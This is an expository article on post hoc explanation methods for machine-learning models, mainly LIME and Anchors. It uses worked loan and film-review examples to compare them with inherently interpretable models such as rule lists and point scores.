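# LIME, Anchors and the case for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes

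## What is a black-box model, and what is a post hoc explanation of one?

LIME and Anchors are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models without examining their internals. They run a trained model on many altered copies of one input, compare the outputs, and report which parts of the input seem to have decided the result. The computer scientists Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018. Their field is now called explainable AI. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a large component for explaining its own advice.

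### The loan model

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and outputs a category, or a probability for each category. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. It describes each applicant by a list of features: yearly income, total debts, missed payments in the last two years, length of credit history, and years in the current job. A training algorithm then uses the bank's records of past loans to adjust the classifier until its outputs match, as closely as possible, who repaid and who defaulted.

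A new applicant earns $38,000, owes $12,000, missed two payments in the last two years, has a six-year credit history and started her current job a year ago. The model outputs 0.31, a 31% probability of default. If the bank rejects everyone above 20%, it rejects her. In symbols, the model is a function *f*, the applicant is an input *x*, and *f*(*x*) = 0.31. Neither she nor the loan officer can tell from the number alone which of the five features produced it.

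Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a prominent critic of explaining models after the fact, distinguishes two kinds of black box in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand, or because its owner keeps it secret.

A set of 400 "boosted" decision trees is an example of the complicated kind. Each tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that ends in a number, and the model adds up the 400 numbers. Anyone with the file can check every step of the sum, but nobody can keep all of it in mind. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a model of this kind to predict late payment or default on loans from the Lending Club website.

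Rudin's example of a secret black box is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand the model if the company published it.

An outsider can at least see which features a complicated but open model uses and examine its parts, but may not even be able to run a secret model on inputs of their choosing. LIME and Anchors need to run the model on chosen inputs, thousands of times if necessary, so they are designed to deal with complexity and can help with secrecy only if the owner allows the queries. Rudin adds that a secret model with few parts is easy to reverse-engineer, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated as well.

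### Explained afterwards, or readable from the start

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. An inherently interpretable model doesn't need one, because its designers restricted its form in advance so that people can follow the calculation itself.

One such form is the rule list. Rudin gives one that an algorithm called CORELS derived from Florida arrest records, and it fits in a few lines:

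1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

Everyone else gets the prediction "no arrest". To explain a prediction, one reads down to the first rule that applies.

Another form is the point score, which doctors have used on paper for decades. An invented one for the bank might look like this:

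| Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments in the last two years | +2 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +1 |
| Credit history shorter than four years | +1 |
| Yearly income above $80,000 | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

The second table comes from a standard formula that turns a score *s* into a probability, here 1/(1 + e^(3 − *s*)). The applicant above gets two points for her missed payments and no other points, so her probability of default is 26.9%. She can check the arithmetic herself and see that if she had missed only one payment, the probability would have been 4.7%.

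Algorithms can produce models of this kind from real lending data. *FasterRisk* (2022) includes a point score for loan default whose totals correspond to risks between 8.0% and 92.0%. The data came from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a model for FICO's home-equity loans that consists of two rules with three conditions each. Such a model can also be long and still be readable for a loan applicant. Rudin imagines a bank that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred short conditions holds, for instance a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her, which is the actual reason for the refusal.

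Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone still has to verify. Their example is attention, the component of a language-processing network that assigns a weight to each word. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but others later found reason to doubt that the weights show how the network reaches its output.

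### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation describes one prediction, or the model's behaviour on inputs close to one input, while a global explanation describes the whole model. For example, "Your two missed payments raised your risk more than anything else" is a local explanation, and "The model relies mostly on missed payments" is a global one. Either can be true while the other is false.

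The Lending Club model shows how much an explanation of one prediction can leave out about the model. For one borrower, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a FICO score of 649 or less was enough by itself for the model to predict "bad loan". For another, whose score was between 649 and 699, the prediction "good loan" also depended on the loan being between $5,400 and $10,000. Each finding describes only part of what the model's 400 trees do, so a person who took the first as a summary of the model would be wrong about the second borrower.

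One way to get a global explanation is to train a simple model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the complicated one. The surrogate learns from the black box's outputs, whereas an ordinary credit-scoring model learns from what borrowers went on to do. Unceta (2018), in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, made interpretable surrogates of credit-scoring models at the bank BBVA. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a simple model cannot capture all of a complex one, and that its readers cannot tell where it fails. They chose instead to explain one prediction at a time.

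### With or without access to the inside

A model-agnostic explainer needs only the model's outputs on inputs that the explainer chooses. It works on an ensemble of 400 decision trees, a neural network or future types of model, so a developer can use it to compare different types on the same terms. A model-specific explainer uses the model's internals. One example is the saliency map, which ranks the pixels of an image by how strongly a tiny change in each would alter the score of a given category. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps for modern image classifiers. Computing one requires tracing the score backwards through the layers of the network, which is very quick but impossible without access to the network's internals.

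LIME and Anchors are both local and model-agnostic. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small surrogate model to the black box's outputs around one input and reports a weight for each of a handful of features. Anchors looks for an if-then rule sufficient for the prediction, so that changes to the rest of the input almost never alter the prediction.

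Two related methods are often discussed alongside LIME and Anchors. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), takes the difference between a model's prediction for one input and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP has a model-agnostic version and faster versions for particular types of model. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and is told that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000.

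LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. An anchor is instead a set of conditions that is enough to keep the prediction the same, and a counterfactual is a change to the input that would change it.

### Matching the outputs and matching the reasons

A post hoc explanation can be good in two senses, and much of the argument about LIME depends on the difference between them.

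Fidelity is how closely the explanation's predictions match the black box's outputs. If the surrogate *g* outputs categories, fidelity is the share of test inputs *z* for which *g*(*z*) = *f*(*z*). If it outputs probabilities, fidelity depends on how far apart *g*(*z*) and *f*(*z*) are on average. Fidelity is always relative to some set of inputs, and *local* fidelity counts only inputs near the one being explained.

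Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects the computation that the model performs. The literature uses the term loosely. The LIME paper calls an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input, which this report calls fidelity.

It is easy to have the first without the second. Suppose the bank keeps its model secret, and the model uses only one feature, the number of missed payments. It outputs 5% for none, 12% for one and 31% for two or more. An analyst who can see only the outputs builds a surrogate from a different feature, years in the current job. The surrogate outputs 5% for five years or more, 12% for two to four years and 31% for less than two. The test data contain six applicants.

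| Applicant | Missed payments | Years in job | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 0 | 6 | 5% | 5% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 12% | 12% |
| D | 1 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| E | 2 | 1 | 31% | 31% |
| F | 4 | 0 | 31% | 31% |

The surrogate has perfect fidelity on these data, but its account of the model is entirely false because the model never uses the job column. The surrogate succeeds because, among these six people, the ones who change jobs often are the same ones who miss payments. The bank tells E that she was too new in her job. She stays for five more years, misses two payments again in the last of those years, and gets the same 31%. A seventh applicant with a clean record and a new job would have exposed the error, since the model would give 5% and the surrogate 31%, but the test data did not include one.

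Correlated features are common in real data. One fault that Martens and colleagues list in credit explanations is citing "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Rudin gives a more troubling example. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race, which is correlated with both in the data she has worked with. An explanation from a fairly accurate surrogate could therefore attribute a prediction of arrest to the person being black.

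Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption behind treating fidelity as sufficient, which is that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The table shows that the same predictions can come from different reasoning. But models that reason in the same way do give the same predictions, so an explanation that predicts different outputs from the model's cannot be a correct account of the model. Low fidelity therefore counts against an explanation, but high fidelity does not show that it is faithful. They also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. "Too new in her job" is plausible but wrong. They consider strict faithfulness unrealistic because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

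Even a fully faithful explanation describes only the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and point out that a model can predict well from features that don't cause the outcome.

### Who wants explanations

Developers want explanations to help them find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on that data would score well in tests and fail in a hospital, and an explanation that listed the ID number among the reasons would reveal the fault. Finding faults seems to have been the main use of explanations, at least at first. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that most deployed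 explanations went to the engineers who had built the model.

Decision-makers use explanations to judge a model's predictions. In the LIME paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who has information about the patient that the model lacks can then decide how much to trust the prediction. Bhatt and colleagues found loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in a similar position.

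Wachter and colleagues name three aims of explanation for people affected by a decision: to understand why it was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. Auditors want to know whether a model is sound and lawful, before or while it is in use. Banks told Bhatt and colleagues that every model they deploy must pass an internal audit, and that they would like to check whether small changes to an applicant's data produce suspiciously large changes in the output.

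These users do not all need the same thing from an explanation. For a doctor, one that usually identifies the cases the model gets wrong might be enough. An applicant who changes her life based on an explanation, or an auditor looking for discrimination, needs it to list features that the model actually uses.

Many of the best-performing models are black boxes, and Ribeiro and colleagues offer explanations to help people decide when to trust these models. Rudin replies that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can understand instead of explaining a black box.

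## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

*LIME*, a 2016 blog post by one of the method's developers, explains how to read LIME's weights with the example of a model that sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity". The model gives one message a 57% probability of being about atheism, and LIME assigns weights of 0.14 and 0.12 to "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message's technical header. If both words were removed, the probability should drop to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

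These weights are the coefficients of a linear model, which starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each feature that is present. LIME fits this model to the black box's outputs in six steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, and write it as a list of ones, one for each part. This list is the interpretable representation.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching some of the ones to zeros, which means removing those parts.
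3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a proximity weight, which is 1 for the original and smaller the more a copy differs from it.
5. Choose the *K* parts that best account for the outputs, where *K* is a small number set by the user.
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs using only those *K* parts, so that errors on copies with a high proximity weight count for more.

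The parts LIME uses in its explanation can differ from the ones the black box works with. Many text classifiers, for example, turn each word into a long list of numbers that means nothing to a person. LIME gives the classifier a text with some words removed, which the classifier converts to numbers as usual, so LIME can still explain the prediction in terms of words.

### A two-word example

Suppose a model scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and gives "not bad" a score of 0.9. It gives "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1, and an empty review 0.5. LIME normally makes thousands of copies of a review by removing words at random, but two words allow only four versions, so this example uses each version once. It halves a version's proximity weight for each word removed.

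The best-fitting linear model is

*g* = 0.1 + 0.5 · not + 0.2 · bad

where "not" and "bad" are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Version | Black box | Proximity weight | Linear model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| neither word | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

LIME measures the fit by squaring each error, multiplying each square by its proximity weight and adding the results, which gives 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.09. No other choice of the three numbers in *g* gives a smaller total.

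The linear model predicts 0.8 for the review itself, where the black box outputs 0.9. LIME doesn't require the two to agree on the input it is explaining. Raising the constant from 0.1 to 0.2 would make them agree, but the total error would grow to 0.1125 because the fit to "not" and "bad" alone would get worse.

The word "bad" also gets a positive weight, although the black box gives "bad" alone a score of only 0.1. In this model, "bad" raises the score by 0.5 (from 0.4 to 0.9) when it appears next to "not", and lowers it by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.1) when "not" is absent. A linear model gives each word only one weight, so the fit averages the two effects. The versions with "not" have two thirds of the total proximity weight, so the weight for "bad" is ⅔ × 0.5 − ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.2. The sign is right for this review, since deleting "bad" lowers the score, but the score falls by 0.5 rather than 0.2.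 A reader would be wrong to conclude from the positive weight that the model treats "bad" as praise.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input *x* as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of  L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

- *f* is the black box. For a classifier, *f*(*x*) is the probability of one particular category, and LIME explains each category separately.
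- *G* is a family of models simple enough for people to read, and *g* is one member of it. The paper allows decision trees or rule lists, but uses linear models throughout.
- π*ₓ* is the rule that gives each altered copy its proximity weight.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*.
- Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.
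- "argmin" means the *g* for which the sum is smallest, and ξ(*x*) is the name for that *g*.

The loss is the weighted sum of squared errors from the example:

L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) = Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

Here *z′* is an altered copy written as ones and zeros, *z* is the same copy in the form that the black box accepts, and the sum runs over all copies. The proximity weight comes from an exponential kernel:

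π*ₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

*D* is a distance between the original and the copy. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and changing it can change the explanation considerably. If *D*² is the number of removed words, a σ of about 1.2 produces the halving in the example.

For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if *g* has at most *K* non-zero weights and to infinity if it has more, so *K* is a strict limit on the length of the explanation. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take far too long, since a review with just 100 different words contains about 1.2 billion sets of six. LIME approximates the answer with the Lasso, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Local Surrogate (LIME)*, a textbook chapter, describes starting with a λ so high that every weight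 is zero, then gradually lowering it so that features enter the model one after another until there are *K* of them. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected features, so LIME refits those features using weighted least squares without the penalty.

With *K* = 1, the "not bad" explanation would keep only "not", and the fit would be 0.23 + 0.5 · not. The total error would rise from 0.09 to 0.11. A shorter explanation is easier to read but matches the black box less closely, and the user has to decide how to balance the two.

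The LIME package differs a little from the paper. According to its documentation, the Lasso is optional. By default, the package adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large weights.

### Text, images and tables

The steps are the same for every kind of data, but "removing a part" has a different meaning in each.

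For text, the parts are the distinct words of the document. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), the package makes each copy by picking a random number between one and the number of distinct words, then deleting that many distinct words at random. Deleting "good" removes every occurrence of it. The package makes 5,000 copies by default. The proximity weight depends only on the share of distinct words missing. With the default settings, it is about 0.98 when a tenth are missing, 0.50 when half are missing and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing. For models sensitive to word order, the package can instead treat each occurrence of a word separately and replace deleted occurrences with a placeholder.

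Single pixels would be useless as parts of an image, so LIME first divides the image into "superpixels", patches of similar colour. In the 2016 paper, removing a patch means greying it out. The package instead fills the patch with its average colour by default (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). It makes 1,000 copies of the image and hides each patch with probability ½ in each copy. An image typically has around 100 patches, so almost every copy has between 35 and 65 of them hidden. LIME then shows the user the original image with the patches that have the largest positive weights, usually five, highlighted.

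Ribeiro and colleagues applied the image version to Inception, a neural network from Google, using a photograph that included an acoustic guitar. The network's top three categories were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The patches that counted most towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments, so the mistake was understandable. In 2016, explaining one prediction took about ten minutes for Inception and under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Nearly all of that time goes into running the black box on the copies.

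Tables are harder, because there is no obvious way to remove someone's income. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the package's solution in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME takes a dataset, not necessarily the black box's training data, and divides each numerical feature into four bins that each hold a quarter of the records. Suppose the second income bin at the bank from the previous section runs from $25,000 to $41,000. The applicant who earns $38,000 falls into it, so her interpretable feature is "income between $25,000 and $41,000". To make a copy, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for every feature and draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Each interpretable feature is 1 if the copy's value falls in the applicant's own bin and 0 otherwise.

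The explanation therefore refers to her income bracket and cannot show what a raise from $38,000 to $40,000 would do, since both incomes are in the same bin. LIME also draws each feature independently, even when features are strongly correlated in the data, so some copies describe implausible applicants, such as one with twenty years in the current job and a one-year credit history. For categorical features, LIME draws a value according to how common it is in the data and sets the feature to 1 if the value matches the applicant's own.

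### Choosing explanations that represent the whole model

To judge a model as a whole, a developer would need to see many explanations, but has time for only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number of explanations a person is willing to read the budget, *B*. Their method for choosing which *B* explanations to show is called submodular pick, or SP-LIME.

It begins by explaining a large number of inputs and arranging the results in a table *W*, with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of feature *j*'s weight in the explanation of input *i*, ignoring the sign. For text, the importance of a feature over the whole table is the square root of its column's sum:

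*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set *V* of explanations is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of them. A feature counts once, however many explanations in *V* contain it. SP-LIME looks for the set of at most *B* explanations with the highest coverage. Here is an invented example with three reviews:

| | "boring" | "waste" | "superb" | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
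| Review 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Review 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Review 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Importance | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks Review 1 first. Review 2 has the second-highest coverage on its own, but it would add nothing because Review 1 already contains "boring". Review 3 adds 0.5 to the coverage, so SP-LIME picks it second, and the developer sees all three words.

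This method is called greedy because at each step it picks the explanation that adds the most coverage to those already chosen. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for large tables. But coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. For such functions, the greedy method provably reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

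The guarantee is about coverage of the features in LIME's explanations. If those explanations are wrong about the black box, SP-LIME will choose a varied set of wrong explanations. It can also take a lot of computation. By default, the package explains 1,000 inputs to choose five, which takes five million runs of the black box at 5,000 copies per input. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to choose a set of explanations for images, where "patch 12" in one picture is unrelated to "patch 12" in another.

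### Tests with simulated users

Before testing LIME with people, Ribeiro and colleagues ran three automated tests. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews.

"Why Should I Trust You?" first tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. This requires knowing which features those are, so the test used decision trees and sparse logistic regressions (weighted sums of a few features, converted into a probability), which people can read directly. Both were trained to use at most ten words for any review. LIME then listed ten words for each test review, and recall was the share of the words used by the model that appeared in the list. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both types of model on both datasets. A simpler method, which removes one word at a time and keeps the words whose removal lowers the prediction most,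 did much worse on decision trees, since removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words among many irrelevant ones, but recall is a lenient measure. It ignores the sign and size of the weights, and it doesn't penalise a list for including words the model never used. The "not bad" explanation would score 100%. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) proposes a stricter test that compares the explanation's numbers with each feature's true contribution in two simple models, logistic regression and naive Bayes.

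Both tests use interpretable models because the right answer is known only for those, but such models don't need LIME to explain them. High recall on a decision tree that uses ten words doesn't establish that LIME would do as well on a neural network.

The second test did include black boxes, among them a forest of 1,000 decision trees that represented words as lists of numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they deleted all of those words from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation, and distrusted a prediction if subtracting the weights of the untrustworthy words would have changed the linear model's answer. Users with LIME explanations judged predictions more accurately than users with any of the three alternative methods, for every model and both datasets. However,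 two of the alternatives give no weights to subtract, so their users followed the cruder rule of distrusting any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. The test also defines the right answer by deleting words and rerunning the model, as LIME does with its copies of the review. It therefore measures fidelity on shortened reviews and gives little evidence of how the model computes its output.

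In the third test, the simulated user had to choose between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could use them to help predict the class. In the final test data, they appeared equally often in both classes. The researchers then trained pairs of forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points, so validation accuracy alone could not show which forest was better.

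The simulated user looked at a few explanations from each forest, marked any of the ten meaningless features that appeared, and chose the forest in which fewer predictions depended on them. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick led the user to the better forest more often than any other combination. Its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulated user recognised every meaningless feature on sight, but a real developer might not.

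### Limits that the developers stated

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two cases in which LIME cannot give a good explanation, however many copies it makes.

In the first case, the interpretable representation lacks the property that the model uses. Their example is a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so hiding some patches leaves the rest sepia. LIME will still highlight some patches, but no choice of patches can show that the model relied on the sepia tone.

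In the second case, the black box is so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear model imitates it well there. "Not bad" is a small example, because the effect of one word depends on the other. A decision tree that checks first for "not" and then for "bad" would reproduce all four scores exactly. The objective allows trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues left them for later work. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues, still lists overly simple surrogates, inadequate features and poorly chosen copies among the causes of low fidelity in LIME.

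Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The package computes one such measure, R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the linear model reproduces. For "not bad", R² is 0.62, where 1 is a perfect fit. The package also computes the linear model's prediction for the original input, but prints it only on request. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) criticises LIME for displaying the weights without these predictions, and reports large errors in the linear models behind the explanations it examined.

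## What do LIME's weights measure?

LIME makes its altered copies at random, so its weights differ a little between runs. As the number of copies grows, the weights approach fixed limits, which Garreau and von Luxburg derived for tables, Mardaoui and Garreau for text, and Garreau and Mardaoui for images. All three analyses leave out the step that limits an explanation to *K* features but otherwise follow the LIME package closely.

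If every copy has the same proximity weight, then as the number of copies grows, LIME's weight for a feature in a table or an image approaches the black box's average output over the copies that keep the feature, minus its average over those that change it. In a table, "keep" means that the value stays in the same bin. If the kernel favours copies close to the original, both averages for a table become weighted averages. LIME's weight can be very different from the effect of changing only that feature in the original input.

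### One review, three sets of weights

In the "not bad" example, the word "bad" adds 0.5 to the score when "not" is present and subtracts 0.4 when "not" is absent. LIME's weight for "bad" is an average of these two effects, and the kernel width determines how much each one counts.

If removing a word multiplies a copy's proximity weight by *r*, the best-fitting weights are (0.8 − 0.1*r*)/(1 + *r*) for "not" and (0.5 − 0.4*r*)/(1 + *r*) for "bad".

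| *r* | "not" | "bad" | Question that the weights answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | How much does the word add on average, with and without the other word? |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | The same, but with the case where the other word is present counting double |
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | How much would the score fall if only this word were deleted? |

All three rows describe the black box correctly, but someone who sees only "bad: 0.05" or "bad: 0.50" cannot tell what the number measures. The last row's question can be answered without LIME, by deleting each word once and rerunning the model. Setting a very narrow kernel in the package is a poor way to get the same answer, because almost all copies then have a proximity weight near zero, and the mild penalty in the final regression pulls every LIME weight towards zero.

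With real models, changing the kernel width can change the sign of a word's weight. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document and found it negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25 (written as 25 in the code, which multiplies distances by 100). The two know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

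### Linear models and the vanishing feature

A linear model is the easiest test for LIME, because its slopes already show what each feature does. If *f*(*x*) = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, then *a*ⱼ is the change in output when feature *j* increases by one unit. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated what LIME returns for such a model. They simplified the method slightly: the data follow a bell curve, and a copy's proximity weight depends on the actual distance between its values and the original's. LIME's weight for feature *j* then converges to

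−*a*ⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

Here αⱼ is the share of the total proximity weight that belongs to copies whose feature *j* lies in the original's bin. The weighted copies again follow a bell curve along feature *j*, and θⱼ is proportional to the curve's height at the bin's upper edge minus its height at the lower edge. Neither αⱼ nor θⱼ depends on the model. Together they multiply the slope *a*ⱼ by the feature's average value inside the bin minus its average value outside it.

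LIME's weights are proportional to the model's slopes, but each feature has its own multiplier. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on *f* = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight further features that did not affect the output. At kernel width 1, the first two weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size, and the other eight were close to zero. At kernel width 0.53, the second feature also disappeared from the explanation. They advise against reading much into the size of the weights.

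LIME can give zero weight to a feature that a linear model uses. As an invented example, suppose the feature's values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input's value is 0.43, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. At kernel width 1, the multiplier is 0.18. As the kernel narrows, the average of the weighted copies moves toward 0.43. At width 0.53 it is 0.34, the middle of the bin, so copies inside and outside the bin have the same average value. The linear model then gives both groups the same average output, and LIME's weight is zero. At width 0.3 the multiplier is −0.14, so a feature that raises the output gets a negative weight.

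The LIME package does not have this fault. Its proximity weights depend only on how many of a sample's features fall outside the input's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in their later paper that, with such weights, the kernel width has no effect on the explanation of a linear model. LIME's weight for a feature is then the model's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value in the input's own bin and the mean of its averages in the other bins.

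But the number of bins can still reduce a feature's weight to zero. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. With the default four bins, the input's bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.8, so the multiplier is 3.3. With five bins, the input's bin runs from −2 to 2 and averages 0, and the other four together also average 0. The multiplier is then zero, so LIME gives the feature a weight of zero however steep the slope. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five in an experiment with ten such features, every weight fell close to zero.

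In the same formula with four bins, a value of −1 has a multiplier of −3.3, although the model's slope is the same as before. A positive weight therefore means that the feature's present value gives a higher output than its other values would on average, not that increasing the value would increase the output.

### Why more copies do not remove the error

Even with unlimited copies, LIME's linear model usually gives a different output from the black box for the input it is explaining. The linear model uses only the bins that the bank's applicant falls into, so it makes the same prediction for everyone who shares all of them, while the black box may give each of these people a different output.

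When the black box is linear, LIME's prediction for her approaches the black box's output for an average copy in her bins as the number of copies grows. Any difference between that output and the black box's output for her remains as error, however many copies LIME uses. When Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their two-feature experiment 100 times, the errors clustered around a value other than zero. Interactions between features also cause error, which is why LIME predicts 0.8 for "not bad" instead of 0.9.

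### How local are the defaults?

For a table with *d* features, the first of Garreau and von Luxburg's two papers gives the default kernel width as 0.75*d*, the second gives √(0.75*d*), and the package's documentation gives 0.75√*d*. With ten features, these widths are 7.5, 2.7 and 2.4.

Even the narrowest of the three is wide. The package's proximity weight is exp(−*m*/(2ν²)), where *m* is the number of features whose bins differ from the original's and ν is the kernel width. At ν = 0.75√*d*, a copy that shares none of the original's bins still gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that shares them all. Copies that share every bin are also rare. Each feature has a ¼ chance of matching, so with the bank's five features, only about 5 of the 5,000 copies match the applicant on every bin. With ten features, the chance is about one in a million per copy.

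By default, LIME's explanation of a row in a table describes the model's average behaviour over most of the data's range, with slightly more weight on the region near the applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg still recommend wide kernels for tables and are satisfied with the default. A wide kernel makes the explanation less local but steadier. In their experiments on wine data, the weights changed sign at some narrow widths and settled down at wide ones.

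### Trees, text and images

The averaging causes a particular problem for decision trees, which divide the inputs into boxes and give one output per box. Suppose a tree divides income and debts into four bins each. It outputs 1 for applicants in both the second income bin and the highest debt bin, and 0 in the other 15 boxes. An applicant in the second income bin with very low debts gets a 0, and changing only her income would not alter that.

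With equal proximity weights, LIME gives her income bin a weight of 0.25, because one of the four boxes in that bin has the output 1 and no box in the other income bins does. At the default width the weight is still above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg call such weights artefacts, because the model is flat around the applicant and a distant box just happens to share her bin on one feature. They expect fewer artefacts in tables with many features, where boxes share a bin less often. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so a forest inherits the artefacts of its trees, although some may cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that proximity weights based on actual distances might help, but their first paper used such weights, and there a narrower kernel made a feature disappear.

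The results for text are more reassuring. With a wide kernel, a word's weight roughly measures how far the average output over copies that keep the word is above or below the typical average over copies that keep another word. Mardaoui and Garreau applied their formulas to a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, those three words got large weights and the rest got weights near zero.

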